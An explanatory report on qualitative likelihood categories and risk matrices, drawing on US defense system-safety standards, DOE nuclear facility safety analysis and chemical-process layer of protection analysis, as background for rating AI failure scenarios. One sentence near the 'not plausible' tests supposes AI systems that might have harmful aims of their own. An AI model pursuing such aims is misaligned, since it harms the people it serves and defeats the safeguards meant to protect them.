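# Qualitative likelihood categories and risk matrices for rating AI failure scenarios

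## What likelihood categories and risk matrices are

A risk matrix is a table that combines two judgments about a possible accident, how likely it is and how bad it would be, into a single risk rating. Each judgment is a category. A likelihood category, which engineers also call a bin, is a named level of probability or frequency, such as "unlikely". A severity category is a named level of harm, such as "critical". Weapons engineers, plant operators and civil servants have used these tables for decades, and people who build or study artificial intelligence now rate its failures in similar ways.

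Someone could use a small risk matrix, with three rows and three columns, to rate the risk of a person slipping on the stone steps outside a house in a town with icy winters.

| Likelihood over one winter | Minor (bruises) | Serious (a broken bone) | Severe (death or lasting disability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Medium | High | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | High |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium |

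The householder judges that a fall with a broken bone is "possible" this winter, finds the matching row and column, and reads off a rating of Medium. Salting the steps each morning would lower the likelihood to "unlikely" and the rating to Low. The exercise takes a minute, which probably explains much of the method's popularity.

The householder also had to choose which outcome of the slip to rate, and the table does not record that choice. The same slip could end in a bruise, a broken hip or a death, and each outcome has its own likelihood and its own cell. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrices* uses fire as its example of this difficulty, since a fire can harm nobody or kill several people. A common solution is to rate the worst outcome that a reasonable person would still take seriously. That settles which cell to use, but it requires a second judgment about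 what counts as reasonable.

### Words, ranges and scores

Likelihood scales come in three kinds. The simplest uses only words, like "possible" in the table above. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) had six levels from "frequent" to "impossible", each with a short definition. "Occasional", for instance, meant likely to occur sometime in the life of an item. The meanings of such words can change. In 1977, "remote" described a hazard so unlikely that engineers could assume a given item would never experience it. In the department's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), "remote" meant unlikely but possible in the item's life, and "improbable" had the old meaning of "remote". An engineer who copied a "remote" rating from an old file into a new one would therefore have overstated the hazard's likelihood.

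The second kind ties each word to a numerical range. In the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the current edition of the same standard, the ranges are an optional example and the ratings are the default for every program. Together they make this matrix:

| Likelihood (example range) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
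| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment, or a loss of $10 million or more. "Negligible" covers injuries that cause no lost workdays and losses under $100,000. A sixth likelihood level, "eliminated", applies to hazards that designers have removed altogether. Training, warning signs and protective clothing do not qualify a hazard for this level.

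The "probable" bin spans a factor of ten in probability and the "remote" bin a factor of a thousand, so two "remote" hazards of equal severity can differ a thousandfold in probability and still get the same rating. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) calls this range compression. It also shows that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller of two risks, an error known as rank reversal.

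Other institutions use different likelihood categories. The US Department of Energy sorts accidents at its nuclear facilities into four, beginning with "anticipated". The British government's National Risk Register, which covers threats to the whole country, uses five. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) lists these as below 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and above 25%, so each boundary is five times the one before. The register's impact levels are also ordered, but they don't increase by a constant factor. Sutherland and colleagues call a matrix that combines these two kinds of scale semi-qualitative.

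The third kind is a score, such as 1 for the lowest likelihood and 5 for the highest. A score is usually only a shorter name for a category, although it looks like a measurement. For example, the British register of 2017 numbered its steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, but each step stood for a likelihood about five times that of the step below.

### Why 4 times 3 means nothing definite

Once categories have numbers, people want to do arithmetic with them. In 1977, the Department of Defense gave one example of a risk assessment that assigned numbers to severity and probability levels and combined them to produce a ranking. Many organizations now multiply the two scores and call the product the risk.

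The trouble lies in the type of scale. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by what a user can do to the numbers without spoiling them. An ordinal scale gives an order and nothing more. The hardness scale for minerals is Stevens's classic case: a harder mineral gets a higher number, but the gaps between the numbers carry no information. Any relabeling that keeps the order is therefore as good as the original. Products do not survive such a relabeling:

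When a risk matrix multiplies likelihood by severity, the ranking can depend on how the categories are numbered. A scenario with likelihood 4 and severity 3 scores 12, which ranks it above a scenario with likelihood 2 and severity 5, which scores 10. Relabeling the top severity category from 5 to 10 raises the second scenario's score to 20 and reverses the ranking.

The first number in each product is likelihood and the second is severity. The ranking flipped because somebody chose a different label, even though the hazards and the order of the severity steps stayed the same.

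A matrix used by the US Army, reproduced in Wall's *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (2011), has the same weakness. It scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequence from 1 to 4, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and Wall found no stated reason for the numbers or the weights. Wall describes the rule as multiplication, but the printed scores are weighted sums. Under the weighted sum, a catastrophe that "almost never" happens scores 2.8 and outranks a "likely" marginal loss at 2.4. Multiplying the unweighted scores reverses the order, with 6 for the marginal loss and 4 for the catastrophe.

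Stevens wrote that averaging ordinal ratings breaks the rules but often gives useful results, and that the averages go wrong to the extent that the steps between categories are unequal. This does little to justify averaging likelihood ratings, because one step on a likelihood scale can be a factor of ten and the next a factor of a thousand.

Multiplication is valid for expected loss, which is the probability or frequency of an event times the size of the harm. If the chance of a broken bone on the steps is 2% a winter and the injury would cost the household $15,000, the expected loss is 0.02 × $15,000, or $300 a winter. Both quantities have a true zero and meaningful ratios, so halving the chance halves the expected loss. Expected loss is therefore the usual standard for testing a matrix. A good matrix should not rate a risk with an expected loss of $300 above one with an expected loss of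 $3,000.

This account of risk is incomplete. Wall argues that risk also depends on how strongly the person deciding wants to avoid each outcome. If a $15,000 bill would ruin a family, they may sensibly pay more than $300 to avoid it. Whoever colors the cells of a matrix builds in a preference of this kind, often without asking the people who will bear the loss.

### Likely per what?

A likelihood means little without a stated period or activity. Frequency is the number of events per unit of exposure, such as falls per year, and can exceed one. Probability is the chance, from 0 to 1, that an event happens at least once in a given period or on a given occasion. The Department of Defense lists several possible units of exposure, including the life of one item, flight hours, missile firings, miles driven and years of service.

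Suppose that members of a household walk down the icy steps 100 times a winter for twenty winters, with a 1 in 5,000 chance of breaking a bone each time. Under the Department's example ranges, this hazard falls into three different likelihood categories, depending on whether the chance is measured for one descent, one winter or all twenty winters.

| Unit of exposure | Probability of at least one broken bone | Category |
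|---|---|---|
| One use (a single descent) | 0.02% | Remote |
| One year (a single winter) | about 2% | Probable |
| A lifetime of occupancy (twenty winters) | about 33% | Frequent |

A broken bone that causes lost workdays counts as "marginal" in the 2012 matrix. The rating is therefore Medium per descent and Serious per winter, though the steps are equally slippery in both cases. Over one winter, frequency and probability are nearly equal, at 0.02 falls and 2%. Over twenty winters, the expected number of falls is 0.4 but the probability of at least one is 33%, because a household can have more than one fall.

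An "unlikely" rating with no stated unit can be accurate for a single use but badly misleading for a decade of use. In 1993 the Department of Defense noted that likelihood categories might need new definitions depending on the quantity of equipment involved, and asked users to state the size of the fleet. A hazard that is "occasional" for one vehicle, meaning likely to occur sometime in its life, will occur several times across the fleet. Since 2012 programs have also had to document any numerical definitions of probability they use.

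### Counts and degrees of belief

The figure of 1 in 5,000 could be a counted frequency, taken from the householder's records of 10,000 icy descents on similar steps, which led to two broken bones. If the householder has no records and simply thinks 1 in 5,000 is about right, the figure is a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is that something will happen, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a degree of belief of 0.2 in an event would regard odds of 4 to 1 against it as a fair bet.

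A rate based on counts and a belief about a unique event can be written as the same percentage and placed in the same cell. Both involve judgment, because using a count to predict means assuming that the future will resemble the past, for example that last decade's winters and shoes are a fair guide. But later data can contradict a rate based on counts, which seldom happens with a belief about a unique event. If the next 10,000 descents bring forty broken bones, the old figure was wrong or the steps have changed.

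System safety engineers have had to work without failure counts from the start because they rate designs that nobody has built yet. In 1977, the Department of Defense acknowledged that engineers generally could not assign a numerical probability early in design. It let them derive a verbal rating from the history of similar systems if they wrote down their reasons. It still generally prefers representative data, but it regards the verbal descriptions as "necessary and appropriate" when no such data exist.

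Wall is much more critical of risk matrices. He argues that experts who estimate likelihoods directly are subject to well-known biases, and that a matrix compounds their errors with vague category words. He would rather have the experts help build a model. For earthquake damage, geologists would supply the rate and strength of earthquakes, engineers and insurers would supply the damage at each strength, and a simulation would combine them. This is good advice when such inputs exist, but there is much less to put into a simulation of a failure with no known rate and no agreed mechanism.

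### Where matrices came from and what people do with them

The US military issued its first system safety standard in 1969. The 1977 edition defined risk by severity and probability and added verbal likelihood levels, and the 1984 edition set out a matrix of five likelihood levels by four severities. Wall traces the reasoning behind matrices to Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who in 1981 defined risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what is the outcome if it does? The military definition is older than their paper, which clearly stated an idea already in use. Cox credits the 1993 military standard and a joint Australian and New Zealand risk-management standard of 1999 with encouraging many organizations and consultants to adopt matrices. The 2012 edition of the military standard is still in use; the Department of the Air Force (2026) refers to its "High" rating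 in safety rules dated May 2026.

Screening is the least demanding use of a risk matrix. The UK Ministry of Defence treats the matrix as a broad-brush technique that can pick out high-consequence issues for closer study. It advises against relying on the matrix alone for those issues or using it to check whether a system meets a numerical safety target. Ranking is a more demanding use. In 1993 the US Department of Defense had engineers consider only severity early in design, when the aim was to eliminate hazards, and add probability later to prioritize the hazards that remained.

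Ratings also determine who must agree to a risk. Under the 2012 rules, an official with the right authority must accept a known risk before anyone is exposed to it, and a representative of the system's users must formally concur if the risk is Serious or High. Moving a hazard from Serious to Medium removes the need for that concurrence, which gives a busy program a reason to prefer the lower category. The program can lower the rating by reducing the risk itself or by interpreting "probable" more leniently. Finally, governments and companies use matrices to explain decisions they have already made. The public version of the British register includes a matrix for readers who took no part in the assessment and see only the final position of each risk.

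AI developers now face the same task. According to analysts at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI calls for developers to assess the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. Some of the worst of these risks have no past cases to count, so their likelihood can only be a degree of belief.

Placing a failure that has never happened in a likelihood category can discipline the judgment, and it can also hide the judgment's weakness. An assessor who has to choose between "remote" and "occasional", name the period and write down the reasons makes a claim that a colleague can attack. But a rating of "remote" gets the same cell and color whether it rests on a million flight hours or an afternoon's discussion.

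## The four likelihood categories used for US nuclear facilities

The US Department of Energy is responsible for laboratories, plutonium-handling plants and waste stores where an accident could release radioactive material. The contractor running such a facility must write a documented safety analysis, which describes what could go wrong and which safeguards protect workers, the public and the environment. The Department of Energy's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014), which engineers call DOE-STD-3009, sets out an approved method for writing one. The standard does not apply to reactors or particle accelerators. Its method includes four likelihood categories and rules on how analysts should choose a category and what they should not use it for.

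The 2014 edition succeeded one from 1994, and both are in use. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for DOE-STD-3009-2014* (2026) repeats a 2015 answer that many existing facilities use the 1994 edition and that federal rules do not require them to switch. Contractors who make major changes to a facility generally have to use the 2014 edition, though senior officials can exempt smaller projects. The Department of Energy's *Hazard and Accident Analysis Handbook* (2024) offers guidance for upgrading older analyses.

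### "Unlikely" over fifty years

The Department defines each category by a range of annual frequencies and a short description. The last column below, added for this report, is calculated for a facility that operates for 50 years.

| Category | Frequency per year | Description | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated | Above 1 in 100 | May occur several times in the facility's lifetime | Above 39% |
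| Unlikely | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Not anticipated in the facility's lifetime | 0.5% to 39% |
| Extremely unlikely | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | Will probably not occur in the facility's lifetime | 0.005% to 0.5% |
| Beyond extremely unlikely | Below 1 in 1 million | All other accidents | Below 0.005% |

The calculation assumes that accidents happen independently at a constant rate. If the rate is f per year, the chance of at least one accident in 50 years is 1 − e^(−50f). This is 39% for a rate of 1 in 100 a year and about 0.5% for a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year. A manager who hears that a fire is "unlikely" could therefore be facing either chance.

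The descriptions fit some parts of their ranges badly. An accident with a frequency of 1 in 50 a year falls under "anticipated", the category for accidents that may occur several times, but the expected number in 50 years is one, and the chance of two or more is only 26%. "Will probably not occur" is a weak description of accidents that have at least a 99.5% chance of not occurring. The Department also gives the 100-year flood as an example of an "unlikely" event, although its frequency of 1 in 100 a year is on the boundary with "anticipated".

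The descriptions refer to a facility's lifetime but the ranges are per year, so they also don't match when the facility has a short life. In a building due to close in five years, an accident with a frequency of 1 in 50 a year has about a 10% chance of happening, but its annual frequency still puts it in the "anticipated" category.

### From likelihood to rank

The Department of Energy uses three levels of consequence, which it defines by radiation dose in rem for the public and for workers elsewhere on the site. For comparison, people in the United States receive about 0.36 rem a year from natural sources.

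| Consequence | Member of the public | Worker 100 meters away | Worker inside the facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 rem or more | 100 rem or more | Death, serious injury or significant exposure |
| Moderate | 5 to 25 rem | 25 to 100 rem | No separate threshold |
| Low | Under 5 rem | Under 25 rem | No separate threshold |

The member of the public is a hypothetical adult who stands where the exposure would be greatest, usually at the site boundary. Chemical releases have similar thresholds, which depend on the concentration in the air. An analyst can then combine consequence and likelihood in an example matrix:

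| Consequence | Anticipated | Unlikely | Extremely unlikely | Beyond extremely unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | I | I | II | III |
| Moderate | II | II | III | IV |
| Low | III | III | IV | IV |

Rank I means a situation of major concern, II a situation of concern, III minor concern and IV minimal concern.

The "anticipated" and "unlikely" columns are identical, so an accident gets the same rank whether it happens more or less than once a century. This leaves three distinct likelihood categories for ranking accidents.

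The 1994 edition, last amended in 2006 (Department of Energy, 2006), did distinguish the two columns, rating a moderate accident "unacceptable" if anticipated and "marginal" if unlikely. It defined severity only in words, such as "considerable" impact off the site. The "anticipated" category had an upper limit of 1 in 10 a year, so more frequent accidents had no category. A severe accident in the "beyond extremely unlikely" category counted as "acceptable", whereas it now gets rank III.

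The older edition also gave analysts more freedom. It presented its four-by-four ranking and a simpler three-by-three matrix as examples. Its only advice on the bins was that they should be broad, typically spanning a factor of 100 in frequency. Since 2014, analysts who choose to rank accidents have had to use the Department's likelihood and consequence thresholds, but the matrix of ranks is still an example.

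Other parts of the Department have filled in the cells differently. A Department of Energy (2005) standard for closing down old facilities gave rank I to moderate accidents in the "anticipated" category, which get rank II in the 2014 matrix. Wall had this sort of choice in mind when arguing that matrices build in somebody's preferences.

### How analysts place a scenario

An analyst starts with the unmitigated likelihood, which is how likely the accident is assuming preventive safeguards fail. According to the Department of Energy, this is generally the frequency of the initiating event, the first event in the chain. If an earthquake could start a fire, the fire gets the same likelihood as the earthquake, even though the earthquake might not ignite anything. When estimating the consequences, the analyst ignores sprinklers, ventilation filters and anything operators might do to stop the accident.

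The unmitigated case still assumes a real building, unlike what the Department of Energy's FAQs call a "parking lot scenario", in which the accident could reach all of the facility's radioactive material. An analyst may count walls that cannot burn and a steel container that would survive the fall being analyzed, though the contractor may then have to maintain the container as a formal safety feature. The analyst may also count a limit on the amount of radioactive material if a specific operating rule enforces it, but not a limit on combustible material. Counting a combustible limit would favor a written rule over engineered protection such as sprinklers before anyone had compared the two.

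If human error causes an accident, the analyst should generally rate the accident as "anticipated" unless there is a good reason to rate it as less likely. For example, the accident might require several independent errors, or workers might rarely perform the task.

For analysts who want a number, the Department of Energy suggests a simple method that was already in the 1994 edition. The analyst multiplies the initiating event's frequency per year by the probability of each later event. A later event gets a probability of 1 if it depends on an earlier one, 0.1 if it is a human error, and 0.01 if it is an independent equipment failure.

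Suppose a crew uses a hoist once a year to lift a heavy load near a tank of radioactive liquid. A spill would require the crew to swing the load over the tank by mistake and the hoist to drop it there. The recipe gives 1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 spills a year, so the spill is "unlikely". But if the analyst judges that the swing would cause the hoist to fail, the second event depends on the first and gets a probability of 1. That judgment raises the frequency by a factor of 100, the full width of the "unlikely" category, to 0.1 a year, and the spill becomes "anticipated".

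The hoist in this example is ordinary equipment. If it were a designated safeguard, the analyst could not count its reliability in the unmitigated case. The Department says analysts use numbers like these for consistency, but it offers no evidence for the three values. Two analysts who follow this method will tend to reach similar estimates, which could still be wrong.

### Would real failure rates help?

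In *A DOE-STD-3009 Hazard and Accident Analysis Methodology for Non-reactor Nuclear Facilities*, Mahn and Walker describe their work at Sandia National Laboratories under the 1994 edition of the standard. Purely qualitative ratings led reviewers to ask for the calculations behind each category, and dismissing an accident as incredible could lead to serious disputes. Mahn and Walker recommend using generic failure data, which are typical rates for equipment failures and human errors published in handbooks. They argue that this makes ratings more consistent and easier to defend, for little extra work.

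One of their examples is a facility where workers move 35 casks of radioactive material a year by forklift. According to the handbooks, a driving accident happens in 1 of every 1,000 transfers, and the cask's lid fails structurally in 5 of every 100 such accidents. The frequency of a breach is therefore about 0.002 a year (35 × 0.001 × 0.05), which is "unlikely". The Department's recipe would give 0.035 a year (35 × 0.1 × 0.01), which is "anticipated".

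The generic figure is more believable here. An error rate of 0.1 would mean three or four forklift accidents a year, which the facility would surely have noticed. The handbook rate also supports the default for human error. If workers make a mistake once in 1,000 attempts and perform a task 250 times a year, they will make the mistake about once every four years, which fits "anticipated". If they perform the task only once a year, the frequency drops to 0.001 per year, and the right category is "unlikely".

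Better data would not have settled another of Mahn and Walker's examples, a fire in a shielded test cell. The most frequent cause they consider is an unexpected chemical reaction after a human error. The facility tests 12 units a year, the reaction occurs in 1 of 1,000 tests, and the sensor that should turn off the ventilation fails 5 times in 100. Multiplying these gives a frequency of 0.0006 a year, or "unlikely". They estimate that if the ventilation carried all 50 curies of plutonium in such a unit up the stack, a person 3 kilometers away would receive about 35 rem. They rate this consequence "low" because they expect no permanent health effects. "Unlikely" and "low" would give rank III in the 2014 matrix.

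The same fire gets a very different rating under the 2014 rules. The analyst can no longer count on the sensor, so the frequency is 12 × 0.001, or 0.012 a year, which makes the fire "anticipated". If the estimate of 35 rem is right, the consequence is now high and the fire gets rank I. The change in likelihood doesn't affect the rank, because the two likelihood columns are identical. The rank changes only because Mahn and Walker set the threshold for a high dose to the public at 100 rem and the 2014 edition sets it at 25 rem, a difference that a handbook of failure rates could not resolve.

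Mahn and Walker acknowledge that their data describe typical US facilities with commercial equipment and knowledgeable staff, and that some steps in a scenario will still need engineering judgment. Analysts also have to check that events are independent before multiplying their likelihoods. Sandia and the Department shared a method but defined their terms differently. At Sandia, "extremely unlikely" meant below 1 in a million a year. The Department calls that category "beyond extremely unlikely" and uses "extremely unlikely" for accidents that can be a hundred or more times as frequent.

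### What a safeguard does to the rank

After rating the unmitigated case, the analyst rates the scenario again with the safeguards included. Preventive safeguards lower the likelihood, and mitigative ones, such as filters, lower the consequence. The Department of Energy suggests 0.01 as a possible failure probability for an engineered preventive safeguard, if the contractor can justify it technically.

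In this example, a high-consequence accident has an unmitigated frequency of 0.1 a year. The contractor installs an interlock, a device that shuts down the process when conditions become unsafe. The interlock fails 1 time in 100. Each further safeguard in this table also fails 1 time in 100, independently of the others.

| Preventive safeguards | Accidents per year | Category | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
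| None | 0.1 | Anticipated | I |
| One | 0.001 | Unlikely | I |
| Two | 0.00001 | Extremely unlikely | II |
| Three | 0.0000001 | Beyond extremely unlikely | III |

The first safeguard prevents 99% of the accidents. Over 50 years it reduces the expected number from 5 to 0.05, but the rank stays the same. A much less effective safeguard can lower the rank. If another high-consequence accident has a frequency of 2 in 10,000 a year, a device that works only two times in three reduces it to about 0.7 in 10,000, which makes it "extremely unlikely" and lowers the rank from I to II. This is the range compression that Cox described, and a contractor who considered only ranks would choose the less effective device.

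Ranks can also favor mitigation, although the Department of Energy generally prefers prevention. Suppose that the accident at 0.1 a year would expose a member of the public to 100 rem, and that the contractor installs a filter instead of the interlock. A filter that removes 99.9% of the material, the example in the Department's FAQs, would reduce the dose to 0.1 rem and change the rank from I to III. The interlock would leave the rank at I. This comparison somewhat favors the filter, because the filter's rating assumes that it works, while the interlock's rating includes its failures.

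### Why ranks do not decide which safeguards are required

The Department of Energy describes ranking as a way to gain perspective and says it does not measure the remaining risk against formal criteria. Analysts can use ranks to select accidents for closer study and to identify scenarios that remain serious after safeguards. Ranks also help the official who approves the analysis confirm that the overall risk is low. In a June 2026 answer, the Department of Energy confirmed that ranking is optional.

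Even for that last purpose, ranks are limited because each one describes a single scenario. A hundred independent scenarios, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, would all be "unlikely", yet together they would produce an accident about once every ten years. The Department of Energy asks for a rough estimate of a facility's total risk only when an existing facility has no workable way to prevent an accident or keep the resulting public dose below 25 rem.

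The requirement for safeguards depends mainly on an accident's consequences. If an unmitigated accident would expose a member of the public to more than 25 rem, the contractor must apply the strictest grade of safeguards, known as safety class. For a dose between 5 and 25 rem, the contractor should consider safeguards of this grade and explain the decision. A dose of 100 rem to a worker 100 meters away triggers a second grade, known as safety significant. So does a possible death or serious injury inside the facility, unless it comes from an ordinary industrial hazard such as a falling object. These requirements apply whether the accident is anticipated, unlikely or extremely unlikely.

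The Department of Energy calls the 25 rem limit a planning tool and notes that it is a fraction of the dose that would cause a prompt death. The limit does not mean that such a dose is acceptable. A dose of between 25 and 100 rem to a worker 100 meters away falls below the second trigger. In its 2026 answer on this case, the Department said safety-significant safeguards are not required, though analysts should look further at doses that approach 100 rem. An accident with a worker dose in this range can rank II, III or IV, depending on its likelihood.

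The reasons for leaving likelihood out come from an appendix that the Department of Energy added to the older edition in January 2000. Estimates of frequency and consequence are both very uncertain, and using only one of them limits the resulting error. The Department also reported that criteria for acceptable risk had generally led analysts to cut the hazard analysis short and miss safeguards that the facility needed. It gave no examples, but an analyst who has reached an acceptable number has little reason to keep looking. The appendix is hard to reconcile with the 1994 table, which labeled some combinations of likelihood and severity "acceptable". The 2014 edition uses only degrees of concern.

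Ignoring likelihood could waste money on accidents that will never happen. The Department responded in 2000 that considering frequency would mostly create more paperwork and would seldom change which equipment needs the strictest grade, because ventilation and filters generally keep public doses far below 25 rem anyway.

Accelerators follow a different approach, in which the risk rank determines whether safeguards are required. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, quotes a 2020 Department of Energy handbook in the risk tables for one of its accelerators. Under that handbook, unmitigated ranks of I or II require safeguards, and ranks of III or IV require no additional ones. An optimistic likelihood estimate can therefore remove the requirement for a safeguard.

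### The one-in-a-million line

Analysts may be tempted to stop thinking about an accident once they have put it in a category called "beyond extremely unlikely." For accidents that start inside the facility, the Department of Energy says that analysts should not use 1 in a million a year as a cutoff for dismissing those that are physically possible, such as a "red oil" explosion.

Red oil can form when equipment heats a mixture of organic solvent and nitric acid, both common in nuclear chemical processing. A red oil explosion happened in 1993 at Tomsk-7, a nuclear complex in Russia. Durant's *"Red Oil" Explosions at the Savannah River Plant* covers explosions at a US site in South Carolina. In a 2003 letter accompanying *Control of Red Oil Explosions in Defense Nuclear Facilities*, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board warned that the threat would last as long as facilities had the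 ingredients and the equipment to heat them.

An analyst could still calculate a frequency below the threshold for such an accident. If the initiating event happens 0.1 times a year and the explosion also requires three independent equipment failures, the recipe gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million a year. If two of those failures share a cause, such as a loss of power, one of the 0.01 factors becomes 1 and the result rises to 1 in 100,000. Operating experience is little help in choosing between these figures, because even 5,000 years of combined operation without an explosion would show, with 95% confidence, only that the frequency was below about 1 in 1,700 a year.

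Mahn and Walker, by contrast, wanted to use generic data to screen out accidents below 1 in a million a year from the set that a facility must be designed to withstand. The 2000 appendix explicitly rejected any such cutoff for accidents that start inside a facility. But the Department allows one for accidents that people cause from outside, such as aircraft crashes, if the analyst calculates the frequency conservatively. It has a separate standard for estimating how often aircraft would hit a facility.

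To exclude an internal accident without a full probabilistic study, the analyst must show that it is "not plausible". The Department of Energy provides two tests for this, neither of which uses numbers, and passing either one is enough:

- **No reason or motive.** The accident would take many unlikely human actions or errors that nobody would have a reason to commit. The analyst has to consider a wide range of motives short of an intent to cause harm, and no such sequence may ever have happened at a nonreactor nuclear facility.
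- **Physical impossibility.** There is a convincing argument from physical laws that the accident cannot happen. The argument must not depend on anything that the facility's safety features or operating rules control.

An argument that a tank cannot explode because an alarm would shut off its heater fails the second test. An argument based on the chemistry of the tank's contents could pass, unless only a safety rule keeps other substances out. The first test is vaguer, since the Department does not say how many actions count as "many". It also excludes deliberate harm, an important omission when applying it to AI systems that might have harmful aims of their own.

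These tests change what the analyst has to defend. Calling a scenario "physically impossible" is a stronger claim than rating it "below 1 in a million", but a single counterexample refutes it. To dispute the probability, a critic has to challenge each of the estimates that were multiplied to produce it.

If it would be too costly or impractical to find safety-class safeguards that meet the normal requirements, the contractor can also carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, which models how combinations of failures lead to accidents and calculates the frequency and consequences of each. The Department of Energy must approve the plan for the study, and the contractor must identify and protect the assumptions behind the results. According to the Department's FAQs, an analyst who uses a fault tree (a diagram of the failures that could combine to cause an accident) only to choose a likelihood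 category does not need to meet the requirements for a full assessment.

If the full assessment puts the likelihood of an internal accident below 1 in a million a year, the analyst still has to consider it, though in less detail. The Department of Energy wants to know whether there is a "cliff edge", where an accident slightly worse than those the facility was built to withstand would do far more harm.

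## Likelihood bands in chemical process safety

Chemical companies have no government or industry standard for their risk matrices, so each one builds its own, "intuitively but arbitrarily" in the words of Primatech, a process safety consultancy. "Unlikely" can therefore mean different things at different plants. To check a rating, many companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which calculates a likelihood from the frequency of the first failure and the reliability of each safeguard that could stop the accident.

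### How a review team rates a scenario

A team of engineers, operators and maintenance staff goes through the plant one section at a time, asking what could push the flow, temperature or pressure outside its intended range, what harm could follow and which safeguards would prevent it. *Common Mistakes Application of a Risk Matrix* (Forde and Stirrup, 2022) draws on guidelines from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, to explain how the team then uses the matrix. Like analysts at nuclear facilities, the team rates the scenario first without safeguards and then with them, and it looks for more safeguards if the second rating is still too high.

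In *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices* (2015), Paul Baybutt, an engineer at Primatech, recommends logarithmic scales, on which each step stands for a factor of ten. One of the example matrices covers the risk to a single person, and each cell gives the factor by which the company must still reduce the accident's frequency.

| Likelihood level (accidents per year) | First-aid case | Lost-time injury | Hospitalization | Fatality |
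|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (up to 0.5) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 (up to 0.05) | Tolerable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 (up to 0.005) | Tolerable | Tolerable | 10 | 100 |
| 2 (up to 0.0005) | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | 10 |
| 1 (up to 0.00005) | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |

A company that adopts this table accepts hospitalizations at ten times the frequency of deaths, a choice that no failure data can settle.

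Baybutt also wants companies to calibrate the matrix by deriving its cells from the highest total risk they will tolerate. Suppose a company limits each worker's risk of dying in a plant accident to 1 in 10,000 a year. If ten scenarios could kill the same worker, an equal share for each is 1 in 100,000 a year. Without this division, every scenario could look tolerable while the worker's total risk was ten times the limit.

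### Layer of protection analysis, step by step

Several chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety published the textbook on it in 2001. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (2026), Bridges, Dowell and Massello, two of whom were principal authors of the textbook, report that some of the originators expected companies to use LOPA on 1 to 5% of the scenarios that a review team finds, mainly the ones that confuse the team. Some clients now insist on it for every scenario. Bridges and colleagues consider this wasteful, because in their experience a good team usually judges at least as well without it.

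Suppose that a reactor needs cooling water to keep a chemical reaction under control. If the cooling fails, the reactor could burst and kill an operator. The analysis has five steps:

1. The analyst chooses one cause and one outcome, here a loss of cooling and a fatal burst.
2. The analyst estimates the initiating event frequency, which is how often the cause occurs. The cooling at this plant fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. A tripped pump, a plugged line or a valve that somebody left closed could each be responsible.
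3. The analyst identifies the independent protection layers. A safeguard counts as one only if it could prevent the accident alone, and if neither the initiating event nor the failure of another layer would disable it. This reactor has two: a high-pressure alarm that prompts an operator to stop the reaction, and a relief valve that vents the reactor.
4. Each layer gets a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. The alarm response fails 1 time in 10 and the relief valve 1 time in 100.
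5. The analyst multiplies these numbers and compares the result with the target, here 1 in 100,000 a year.

The calculation is:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

A fatal burst therefore has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the target. An automatic shutdown system that failed no more than 1 time in 10 would bring the frequency down to the target, if it were independent of the cooling, the alarm and the valve.

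Baybutt's matrix leads to the same answer. Without safeguards, the accident is at level 5 and needs a reduction by a factor of 10,000. The two layers provide a factor of 1,000, which brings it down to level 2, where it still needs a factor of 10. But a team using only the matrix would have had to judge how much reduction the alarm and the valve provide. Baybutt (2013), in *The use of risk matrices and risk graphs for SIL determination*, prefers LOPA for deciding how reliable a shutdown system must be, partly because matrices make it hard to account for a facility's total risk.

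### When both layers fail together

Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the relief valve and the alarm's pressure sensor connect to the reactor through the same short pipe, which solid material sometimes plugs, disabling both. The two layers would then fail together more often, even if each still failed as often as before.

| Share of valve failures caused by a plug | Chance that both layers fail | Fatal bursts | Likelihood level | Reduction still needed |
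|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 years | 2 | 10 |
| One tenth | 0.19% | 1 in 5,300 years | 2 | 10 |
| Half | 0.55% | 1 in 1,800 years | 3 | 100 |
| All | 1% | 1 in 1,000 years | 3 | 100 |

In the last row, the alarm fails whenever the valve does, so it provides no backup. The accident becomes ten times as frequent and moves up one level. On the Department of Energy's scale, it moves from the boundary of "extremely unlikely" to well inside "unlikely". In the second row, the shared pipe nearly doubles the frequency without changing the level, so a team that looked only at levels would miss the increase.

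LOPA cannot handle layers that are not independent. Bridges and colleagues say the analyst must then switch to a fault tree or an event tree, which can represent shared causes.

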